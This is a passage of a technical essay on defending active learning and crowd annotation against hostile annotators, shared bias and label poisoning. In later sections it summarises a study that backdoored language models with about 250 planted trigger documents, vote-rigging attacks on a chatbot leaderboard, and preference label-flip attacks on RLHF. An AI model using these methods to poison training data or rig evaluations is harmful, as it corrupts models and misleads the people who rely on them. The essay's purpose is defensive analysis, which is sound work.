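The earlier formulas give the number of ratings this takes. Suppose half of the raters are reliable (ρ = 0.5), the requester wants the best fifth of the items (q = 0.2), and there are as many items as raters. Without constants and logarithms, the numbers are:

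| Allowed loss in average quality (ε) | Ratings by the requester, 1/(qε²) | Ratings by each rater, 1/(qρ³ε⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 400,000 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 25,000 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 4,900 |

The requester's share is manageable, but no crowd worker will rate 400,000 items, and a project with 10,000 items doesn't have that many. The theorem is therefore not a usable plan for a project of ordinary size.

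Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that far fewer ratings are needed, but they haven't proved it. The rate they hope for would require about 500 ratings per rater in the first row, again ignoring constants and logarithms. They also leave open whether choosing queries in response to earlier ratings would reduce the number needed. Their theorem assumes random assignment, so it does not cover an active learner that picks items by uncertainty.

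A bias shared by all the raters appears in every row of the completed table. The requester can then use their own ratings only to select the least bad rows, and the final set still contains the items that the crowd overrates. The theorem's error bound includes a term, ε₀, for how far reliable raters may depart from the requester's ranking. If the requester gives yes-or-no ratings and the raters rate satire at least as highly as real news, ε₀ must be at least 1, which makes the bound useless.

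A related method has done well in experiments. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, the algorithm estimates each worker's skill from their agreement with others. On a two-class task, skill is 2p − 1, where p is the worker's accuracy, and for independent workers the earlier formula for agreement rates reduces to

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (skill of one) × (skill of the other).

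If a worker agrees 74% of the time with a partner whose skill is 0.8, the worker's own skill is estimated as (2 × 0.74 − 1)/0.8, or 0.6. Each partner provides one such estimate, and a colluding partner can shift theirs to almost any value. The algorithm therefore discards the few highest and lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats the calculation until the skill estimates converge.

The researchers added simulated adversaries to 17 real crowdsourcing datasets and compared the method with 12 others, including majority vote. It did best on 16 of the datasets, and on several large ones it coped even when around half of the workers were corrupted. On the remaining dataset, the ordinary workers seemed unreliable. Without adversaries, other methods sometimes did better, so a project may give up some performance in exchange for protection. The tests do not isolate shared bias, but the trimming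 step could make the effects of that bias worse. If most workers make the same mistakes, their inflated agreement rates look normal, and the algorithm may discard estimates from the few workers who are right.

### Making queries less predictable

An attacker who can predict the selection rule can plant items that it will choose. In the 2017 experiments described earlier, in which an attacker added one item to the pool per round, Miller and colleagues tested a simple remedy, a mixed rule that chooses at random between two criteria. With probability p, it uses maximum expected utility, which picks the item whose label should most increase the model's expected accuracy over all the items. Otherwise it uses uncertainty sampling, which they kept in the mix because it is good at finding classes that nobody knew were in the pool.

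Their artificial data came from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, with centres four standard deviations apart. The learner started with five labelled points per class, had 190 more in its pool, and trained a linear classifier. The handwritten fives and sixes came from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The researchers averaged ten runs of each experiment:

| Selection rule | Under attack | Without an attack |
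|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling only | Slower to learn, especially on the digits | Best rule on the digits |
| Mixed, p from 0.25 to 0.75 | Better as p rises | Little difference between values of p |
| Expected utility only | Fast start, then settles on a worse boundary | Also settles on a worse boundary |
| Random | Holds up well, but ends less accurate than the mixed rules on the artificial data | Poor on the digits |

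The mixed rule therefore sacrifices little performance when nobody is attacking, although on the digits it lost some of the advantage of pure uncertainty sampling. Expected utility alone did worse because it tended to choose many items from the same class.

The attacker in these tests was poorly prepared for the defence. It planted items that lay on the model's decision boundary and had the lowest expected utility, and the other half of the mixed rule avoids such items. An attacker who knew about the mixture might look for harmful items that score well on both criteria. Miller and colleagues expect the mixed rule to help against false labels too, but they didn't test this.

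Random queries may help. After the lie about item 512 in the bisection search, the learner never asks about items 257 to 511, where a correct label would expose the lie. A random query lands in that range about a quarter of the time, so if the answers are honest, the chance that at least one contradicts the lie is 76% with five random queries and 94% with ten. This works only if the learner can reconsider what it has ruled out.

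Random queries don't expose a bias that the whole crowd shares. If annotators mislabel items 257 to 296, a random query in that range returns another wrong label, which agrees with the learner's mistaken cut-off.

### Experiments with hostile annotators

Few of these defences have been tested against hostile annotators in an active learning loop. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) tested that case in *Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles*. (An "oracle" is whoever supplies the labels.) Their method models the annotators and the data together. On real datasets, it did as well as an ideal learner that always receives correct labels, even though only a third of its annotators were genuine and the rest were weak or malicious. It also beat majority vote and GLAD when genuine annotators were in the minority, and even when there were none.

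Majority vote and GLAD are weak baselines here, since both rely on the crowd being mostly right. Matching the ideal learner is much more impressive, but it can't be guaranteed in general, because liars can copy an honest minority's pattern of answers with the items shuffled. Success with one third genuine annotators must therefore depend on how the malicious ones behaved in the tests, or on information other than the annotators' answers. A group of liars following a consistent false rule would be a harder test, as would an honest majority with a shared bias.

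*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) describes a defence in which the learner groups similar items and queries those that differ most from the ones it already has labels for. It also creates extra training images by slightly altering labelled ones. After each batch of labels, it retrains the model and measures its accuracy on a secret set of labelled items. If accuracy has fallen by more than a set threshold, three other annotators relabel the batch. The learner discards any item on which the labels are inconsistent. If the three agree with one another but not with the original annotator, it lowers its confidence in that annotator.

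Lin and colleagues tested a defence on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs, with 3,000 training images and 11 simulated annotators. Ten annotators made random mistakes 5% of the time, and the other labelled every airplane a frog. The defended learner reached 89% accuracy using about a third of the images. A learner that chose images at random and had no defence stayed between 44% and 52%, no better than guessing, even after using all 3,000.

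The gap is hard to interpret. If the 11 annotators had shared the work equally, only about 14% of airplane labels would have been wrong, which doesn't seem enough to reduce a two-class image classifier to guessing. The defended learner also differed from the other in its selection rule and extra training images, as well as its checks on annotators. Even without a hostile annotator, it needed only 572 labels on average to reach 89%, against 1,186 for random selection. The experiment doesn't show how much of the protection came from the secret set and relabelling, or whether a majority vote of three would have done as well. Lin and colleagues note that they used only one dataset.

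A more careful liar could also stay below the threshold, because the learner compares each new model only with the one before it. If the threshold is two percentage points, the liar could lower accuracy by one point per batch for ten batches without triggering a check. A liar among the three checkers can also get correctly labelled items thrown out by disagreeing with the others.

Checks by other annotators can fail when the annotators share a bias. If the secret set contains satire with trusted labels, the fall in accuracy may trigger a check, but three annotators from the same crowd will probably confirm that the satirical pages are news. The learner would then lower its reliability estimate for any annotator who had labelled them correctly.

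Some more recent work on adversaries in active learning concerns attacks other than false labelling. In *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who hides corrupted nodes in a network by adding connections, which is closer to planting items in the pool than to labelling them falsely.

### Controlling who labels what

Many attacks depend on liars reaching the items they care about. Suppose a project sends each page to five annotators, and an attacker wants to control the labels of 20 pages about one company. If annotators can choose their own tasks, the attacker needs only three accounts, which can take three of the five places on every page. If the platform assigns work at random and the attacker controls 10% of the accounts, those accounts would hold a majority on only 0.17 of the 20 pages on average.

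The theory behind several of these defences also relies on random assignment. Awasthi and colleagues draw every annotator at random, and the rank-one method uses random assignment to stop liars from clustering around particular workers. In its simulations, hostile workers did the most damage when they coordinated their answers and shared tasks with many others. On review sites, people choose what to rate, so business owners can use fake accounts to rate whatever they like.

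Random assignment gives weaker protection if annotators can return items without penalty, because an attacker can keep refusing work until a target page comes up. It also conflicts with methods such as CEAL, which choose annotators by their past record.

Limiting the number of labels per account forces an attacker to use more accounts. Controlling those 20 pages takes 60 false labels, so if each account can label only five pages about the company, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of three. Steinhardt and colleagues assign no rater more than twice the intended number of items, and no item to more than twice that number of raters.

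Neither measure helps much if one person can easily open many accounts. An attacker who adds 900 fake accounts to a crowd of 900 honest people will win about half of the votes under random assignment. Checking identities, for example through payment details or official documents, makes it harder for one person to run many accounts. It also makes removal more permanent. In their 2019 review, Miller and colleagues suggest blocking workers whom a model of skill and intention identifies as hostile, but a block achieves little if the person can open another account. However, identity checks can exclude honest people who lack the right documents, and they can't stop someone from selling or lending a verified account.

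None of these controls corrects a shared bias. At best, they make each panel a fair sample of real people, which will have the same bias as the crowd.

### When workers recognise the test

Many projects mix gold questions, which have known answers, into ordinary work and remove people who get too many wrong. This fails if workers can tell which questions are gold. Workers can easily spot them if they are unusually clear-cut, because the project needs to be sure of the answers, or if they recur, because trusted labels are expensive.

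Colluding workers can identify gold questions by comparing which pages they saw. Suppose 100 people work on 1,000 ordinary pages, with five randomly chosen annotators per page, and everyone also answers the same 20 gold questions. Ten colluders will all see every gold question, but on average fewer than one ordinary page will go to four or more of them. Any page that four of them remember is therefore almost certainly a gold question. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly warn that gold questions may fail when students grade one another's work and collude to raise their marks.

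A project can make gold questions harder to recognise by drawing them at random from the ordinary work and retiring them after a few uses, though this means buying more trusted labels. It can also choose which items to check after the crowd has answered, as in the audits described earlier. Awasthi and colleagues' golden queries partly work this way. The algorithm picks a test item after a panel has disagreed about it, so the panel couldn't have known it would be a test. But later annotators must pass the same test before their other labels count, and with enough use they may learn to recognise it. The theorem doesn't cover this, since it assumes each annotator labels items by a fixed rule.

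Gold questions can detect shared bias, but only if they include the affected items. If five of 100 gold pages are satire, annotators who mislabel only the satire score 95% and pass. If half are satire, the same annotators score 50% and the project dismisses them, when explaining how to label satire might have been enough. If the person who wrote the gold answers shares the crowd's bias, the test penalises the annotators who recognise satire.

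## How should a growing project combine the defences?

A project that can't tell honest error from sabotage could use one defence designed for the worst case, without judging annotators' motives. A voting rule that limits the harm from annotators who may behave in any way also limits the harm from those who are tired, careless or confused.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives this idea some theoretical support. In its model, n annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and k of them are hostile annotators who know the true answer, see everyone's reports and collude. The honest annotators are equally accurate, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way. The paper's rule counts yes as 1 and no as 0, drops the k lowest and k highest answers, and averages the rest. If seven of ten annotators label a page as news and the project allows for two hostile annotators,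 dropping two votes from each side leaves five against one, which gives a 0.83 probability that the page is news.

Guo and Kong measure loss as the distance between this forecast and the truth. They prove that no other rule has a better worst case, as long as the share of hostile annotators stays below a limit that depends on how accurate the honest ones are. The worst case depends on the hostile share but not on the size of the crowd.

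The guarantee is modest, though. If honest annotators are wrong 20% of the time and 10% of the crowd is hostile, the average loss can reach 0.2 × 0.9/0.8, or 22.5%, which is slightly worse than asking one honest annotator. Five honest annotators who err independently would produce a wrong majority only 6% of the time, but a worst-case guarantee must also hold when their errors are correlated.

The rule also doesn't correct a shared bias. Suppose eight of ten annotators call a satirical page news and two don't. With k = 2, the rule drops both dissenters and puts the probability of news at 1, whereas a plain average would give 0.8. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes only that honest answers are informative over all the questions taken together. Other worst-case defences assume more. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method needs a majority whose errors are independent, and golden queries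 can remove most of an honest crowd for mislabelling one kind of page.

A single worst-case rule can cap the damage from a hostile minority, but a project still needs information from outside the crowd to find out when the majority is wrong.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A project that mistakes an attack for noise will probably buy more votes per page. Extra votes help if the liars are few and the platform assigns pages at random. With 10% liars in the crowd, for example, a majority of five votes is wrong on fewer than 1% of pages. Extra votes fail if the liars can choose their pages, because they need only a few more accounts to outvote a larger panel. The liars also stay in the crowd, so the damage continues until someone detects the attack another way.

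Mistaking bias for an attack does a different kind of harm. Suppose 70% of a large crowd calls satire news and 30% doesn't. Random panels of five then get 84% of satirical pages wrong. If the project removes the 30% as suspected saboteurs, the panels get every satirical page wrong, and the project loses almost a third of its workers, whose other labels may have been fine.

Under a shared bias, extra votes can also create false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study a platform that already has a label for an item and asks reviewers, one after another, to pass or fail it. The probability of a pass is

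- σ(w) if the label is right and no bias is at work, and
- σ(−w + d) if the label is wrong but a shared bias favours it,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), w is the reviewers' ability to tell right from wrong, and d is the strength of the bias. With w = 1 and d = 2, both probabilities are 73%, so reviews can't distinguish the two cases.

A program that treats the reviews as independent multiplies the odds that the label is right by 2.7 for every pass and divides them by 2.7 for every fail. If it starts 70% confident in a wrong label, 15 passes and 5 fails will raise its confidence above 99.99%. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever d is greater than w, its confidence in the wrong label approaches certainty as reviews continue. In the example with d = 2, a program that allows for a 20% chance of bias will instead settle at about 90%, and further reviews of the same kind won't change that.

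Asking for a fresh label without showing the existing one can break the deadlock if the bias affects that question differently. JABER plans when to ask for a review, a fresh label or an expert's decision. In simulations that made errors expensive, it accepted a wrong label in 4% to 10% of cases, against 11% to 17% for a program that ignored bias. The combined cost of checks and errors fell by only 3% to 11%, even though the simulated reviewers followed JABER's own model. The work covers only checks on single labels, not attackers or the choice of queries.

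Whether to exclude a suspicious group depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If keeping a hostile group would do ten times as much harm as excluding an honest one, exclusion is the better choice once the probability of hostility passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. A less drastic first step is to keep the group's labels out of training for a while, continue to pay its members, and buy trusted labels for a few of the pages they dispute. This does less harm if the group turns out to be honest, because the project can reverse the decision, while people it has dismissed may not come back.

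### A plan for 10,000 labels

Suppose the news project has 100,000 pages, 50 annotators and a budget of 10,000 labels. For simplicity, the plan counts an expert's label as one label from the budget, although it would cost more in practice.

| Step | Labels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set: 500 random pages, three votes each | 1,500 | Theorem that early corruption can do permanent damage; the size is a judgment |
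| Trusted reserve: 300 pages for a secret test, 450 for spot checks | 750 | Theorem that labels alone can't always show who is right; the size comes from sampling arithmetic |
| Eight rounds of 200 pages picked by the selection rule, three votes each | 4,800 | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 50 random pages in each round, three votes each | 1,200 | Experiment on planted items; the share is a judgment |
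| Two more votes on each of 500 influential pages | 1,000 | Experiments on relabelling; choosing pages by influence is a judgment |
| Money to redo one round | 750 | Judgment, with one real case |
| Random assignment, hidden from annotators | None | Theorems that assume random assignment; experiments show that hiding can fail |

The theorems support single steps under their own assumptions, and none of them covers the whole plan.

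The starting set is random so that earlier answers cannot influence which pages are in it. Each page in it gets three votes from the outset, because a false label does the most damage early.

The 300 trusted pages for the secret test come from the whole pool, and no annotator sees them. They have a 95% chance of including at least one page affected by an error that covers 1% of the pool. They also measure the classifier's accuracy to within about three percentage points. The project uses the other 450 trusted labels for spot checks, 50 after the starting set and 50 after each round. Half of the checks are on pages where the votes split. The other half are on random pages, because a bias that all annotators share doesn't make them disagree.

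The random queries are meant to expose lies, as in the bisection search. If the model is confidently wrong about 5% of the pages in the pool, a round with 50 random pages has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. Twenty per cent is a guess at a sensible share, and a project that trusts its annotators could use less.

A page is influential if flipping its label would change many predictions, which the program can test by retraining a small model with the label flipped. If annotators independently err 10% of the time, three votes per page leave about 14 of the 500 influential pages mislabelled, and five votes leave about four. The two extra votes per page therefore use 1,000 labels to correct about ten pages. For ordinary pages, that money would be better spent labelling 333 new ones with three votes each. The extra votes are worth buying only where one error affects many predictions,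 as a wrong first answer does in a bisection search. They should come from annotators who have not seen the page or its current label.

The platform should assign pages to annotators at random and mix the pages the model selects with randomly chosen ones, so that annotators can't tell which pages the model is unsure about. But hiding information may not be enough. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers from two unnamed language models, and the votes determine a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that simple word counts can identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation, an attacker needed 557 false votes to push the top model down one place.

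Because the site paired models at random, the simulated attacker needed about 35,000 interactions to get enough chances to cast the 557 votes. But *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found strategies far more efficient than rigging only the target model's own comparisons. In its simulations, which used a record of 1.7 million past votes, attackers could raise a model's rank with hundreds of new votes. Similarly, an annotator in the news project can recognise a company's name on a page without access to the assignment list, and labels for other pages can also change how the classifier treats that company.

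The last part of the plan is deciding when to stop. The project could stop if accuracy on the secret test falls four points below the best result so far, which also catches a slow decline, or if a round's 25 random spot checks find three wrong labels on the same kind of page. If annotators err independently 10% of the time and each page gets three votes, chance alone would produce three wrong labels across all kinds of page in about 3% of rounds. After a stop, the project should restore both the model and the state of the search, including any candidate classifiers discarded since the suspect labels arrived.

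*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had to take similar steps with a real crowd. Its first two batches of 1,000 posts had agreement scores of 0.75 and 0.71, below the expected score of about 0.80. Inspection showed that several prolific workers were labelling without reading. After their labels were removed and the posts relabelled, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.91. The study later restricted the work to people with a record of at least 20 satisfactory labels.

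The paper calls the excluded workers malicious, but it describes people putting in little effort for pay. They had passed the platform's usual checks, which require a 98% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Removing dissenters tends to raise agreement whether or not they were right, so trusted labels for some of the disputed posts would have been a better test than agreement.

### What changes at a million labels

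Some defences cost no more per label when the project grows a hundredfold. Each page still needs about three votes, and random assignment remains nearly free. In the algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues, the average number of votes per item doesn't grow with the dataset either. Random queries can become a smaller share of the total, because 400 random pages have a 98% chance of including at least one from a region that covers 1% of the pool, whatever the pool's size.

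The number of trusted labels need not grow with the project if the goal is to find errors that affect a fixed share of pages. The 300 test pages measure accuracy just as well for a larger project. The number of golden queries needed, and of the requester's own ratings in Steinhardt and colleagues' method, also has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The reserve could therefore stay at 750 labels as the project grows, falling from 7.5% of all labels to less than 0.1%.

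A larger project may still benefit from more trusted labels. Herde and colleagues define active learning's aim as minimising the sum of annotation cost and misclassification cost. If the finished classifier will sort a hundred times as many pages, each extra percentage point of accuracy prevents a hundred times as many mistakes, while a trusted label costs the same. However, Ibrahim and colleagues note that elaborate ways of managing annotators become harder and less cost-effective as data volumes rise.

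Adding clean data does not stop an attack that needs only a fixed number of false labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 planted documents the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 it failed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Success depended on the number of planted examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

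Suppose 250 false labels are enough to do harm at any scale. They make up 2.5% of 10,000 labels but only 0.025% of a million, so a random audit has to grow in proportion to the project. The table assumes three votes per page and 200 labels per annotator, so the crowd grows from 50 people to 5,000.

| | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels for a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of labels | 299 | 299 |
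| Trusted labels for a 95% chance of finding one of 250 false labels | About 120 | About 12,000 |
| Pages that two annotators have in common, on average | 8 | 0.08 |
| Accounts an attacker needs to make up 10% of the crowd | 5 | 500 |

Tests that compare pairs of annotators stop working unless the project restores some overlap, for instance by giving small, randomly chosen groups a common set of pages. Random assignment and identity checks become more valuable because an attacker needs more and more accounts to win votes. The reward for an attack also rises as more people use the model.

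The result from Souly and colleagues does not carry over directly to crowd labels, because their attacker wrote whole examples, including the trigger, and the learner didn't choose its data. Attacks with other goals may also need far more false data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that misleading a language model through a fixed set of human preferences may require a large number of planted comparisons. A hidden trigger is probably easier to teach because the clean examples never contradict it.

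### When language models do the labelling

Many projects now use language models as annotators, either alone or alongside people. Several recent studies show that these models' errors overlap heavily, even when the models come from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers sets of 1,000 items each from three datasets. In the main one, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had already given an answer, and their majority served as the reference. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the number of independent votes that k models are worth is

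k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding models cannot raise that figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% predicted for models that err independently, after allowing for shared difficulty. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene method or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any dataset. The best single model roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other two, but finding that model requires trusted labels.

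Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same items are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison with models favours people, because the reference answer is itself a human majority. When most people make the same mistake, it counts as correct and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Better models may not remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent votes, but the correlation was stronger among the most accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models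 and another kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

If language models cast all three votes per page in the 10,000-label plan, a correlation of 0.39 would make those votes worth only 1.7 independent votes. The project should therefore keep people in its panels and get its trusted labels from experts who don't consult the same models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data, because the best method depends on whether errors are shared by nearly all the models or only by a small group.

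Crowd workers who secretly copy a model's answers can turn a human panel into something similar. If 40% of workers copy the same model, its answers make up at least three of the five votes, a majority, on 32% of pages. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the workers who copy are spread throughout the crowd.

Copying also makes a project more likely to mistake honest workers for cheats. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, including up to 20% who copied GPT-4. They measured how often each detection method would rank an honest worker above a cheat, where random guessing would score 0.5.

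| Detection method | Average score | Score that 90% of simulated crowds exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other workers | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement, after allowing for the model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the worst tenth of crowds, the first two methods were more likely to flag the honest worker than the cheat. The third method, the researchers' own test described earlier, doesn't require a model answer for every item. Model answers for half of the items were usually enough to beat the standard version of the test, and sometimes a fifth were enough. But the simulated cheats used only simple strategies.

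The Kohli and Zhang studies both used fixed sets of items, so their results don't show what happens when a learner chooses the queries. If the classifier and its annotators share a misconception, the classifier may be confident about the pages they get wrong, and uncertainty sampling would avoid those pages. Sending randomly chosen pages to human experts would be the natural safeguard.

### Actively chosen preferences

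Developers of language models also collect preferences as labels. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Some comparisons are more informative than others, so researchers have begun to select them actively. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of comparisons based on the difficulty of the problem at hand rather than the worst case. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents a complete system for choosing comparisons and warns that such a system may amplify the biases of its annotators or automated judges.

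An earlier theoretical work covers actively chosen comparisons when some answers are false. In the setting of Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, the learner picks two options in each of T rounds. An adversary sees the pair and the honest answer, then decides whether to flip it, up to C times in total. The learner's regret is the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best available ones. Leaving out logarithms and a factor common to both terms, it is of the order of

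d√T + dC,

where d is the number of features that describe the options. Di and colleagues prove that this is close to the best any algorithm can do.

Their algorithm gives less weight to answers about the comparisons it is most uncertain about, so no single flipped answer can change its estimates much. Active learning selects these comparisons because their answers are informative, so the defence also reduces how much the algorithm learns from each one.

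The two terms in the formula are equal when C = √T. With 10,000 comparisons, the learner can absorb about 100 flips, or 1% of the answers, before they dominate its regret. With a million comparisons, it can absorb about 1,000, or 0.1%. So as a project grows, an attacker who can corrupt a fixed share of the answers becomes a bigger threat, while one limited to a fixed number of flips becomes a smaller threat. In the hidden-trigger attacks, by contrast, a fixed number was enough at every size.

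Di and colleagues assume that honest answers follow the true reward, so a bias that annotators share creates the same dilemma as in Chen and colleagues' theory. Suppose people wrongly prefer the longer answer in 5% of comparisons. If the project counts those answers as flips, the number of flips, C, is 5% of the number of rounds, T, and the bound on regret per round never falls towards zero. If the project treats the preference for length as part of the reward, the learner will reproduce it.

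Each of these problems has had some study on its own. Kohli found that nine models were worth two independent votes on a fixed set of preference pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that most defences for fixed preference data address random noise, and proposes one for deliberate flips. But none of these works tests shared bias and hostile flips together on actively chosen comparisons. A project facing all three has to rely on judgment. It could reasonably begin by sending some randomly chosen pairs to trusted raters and using their answers only to check the reward model, not to train it.
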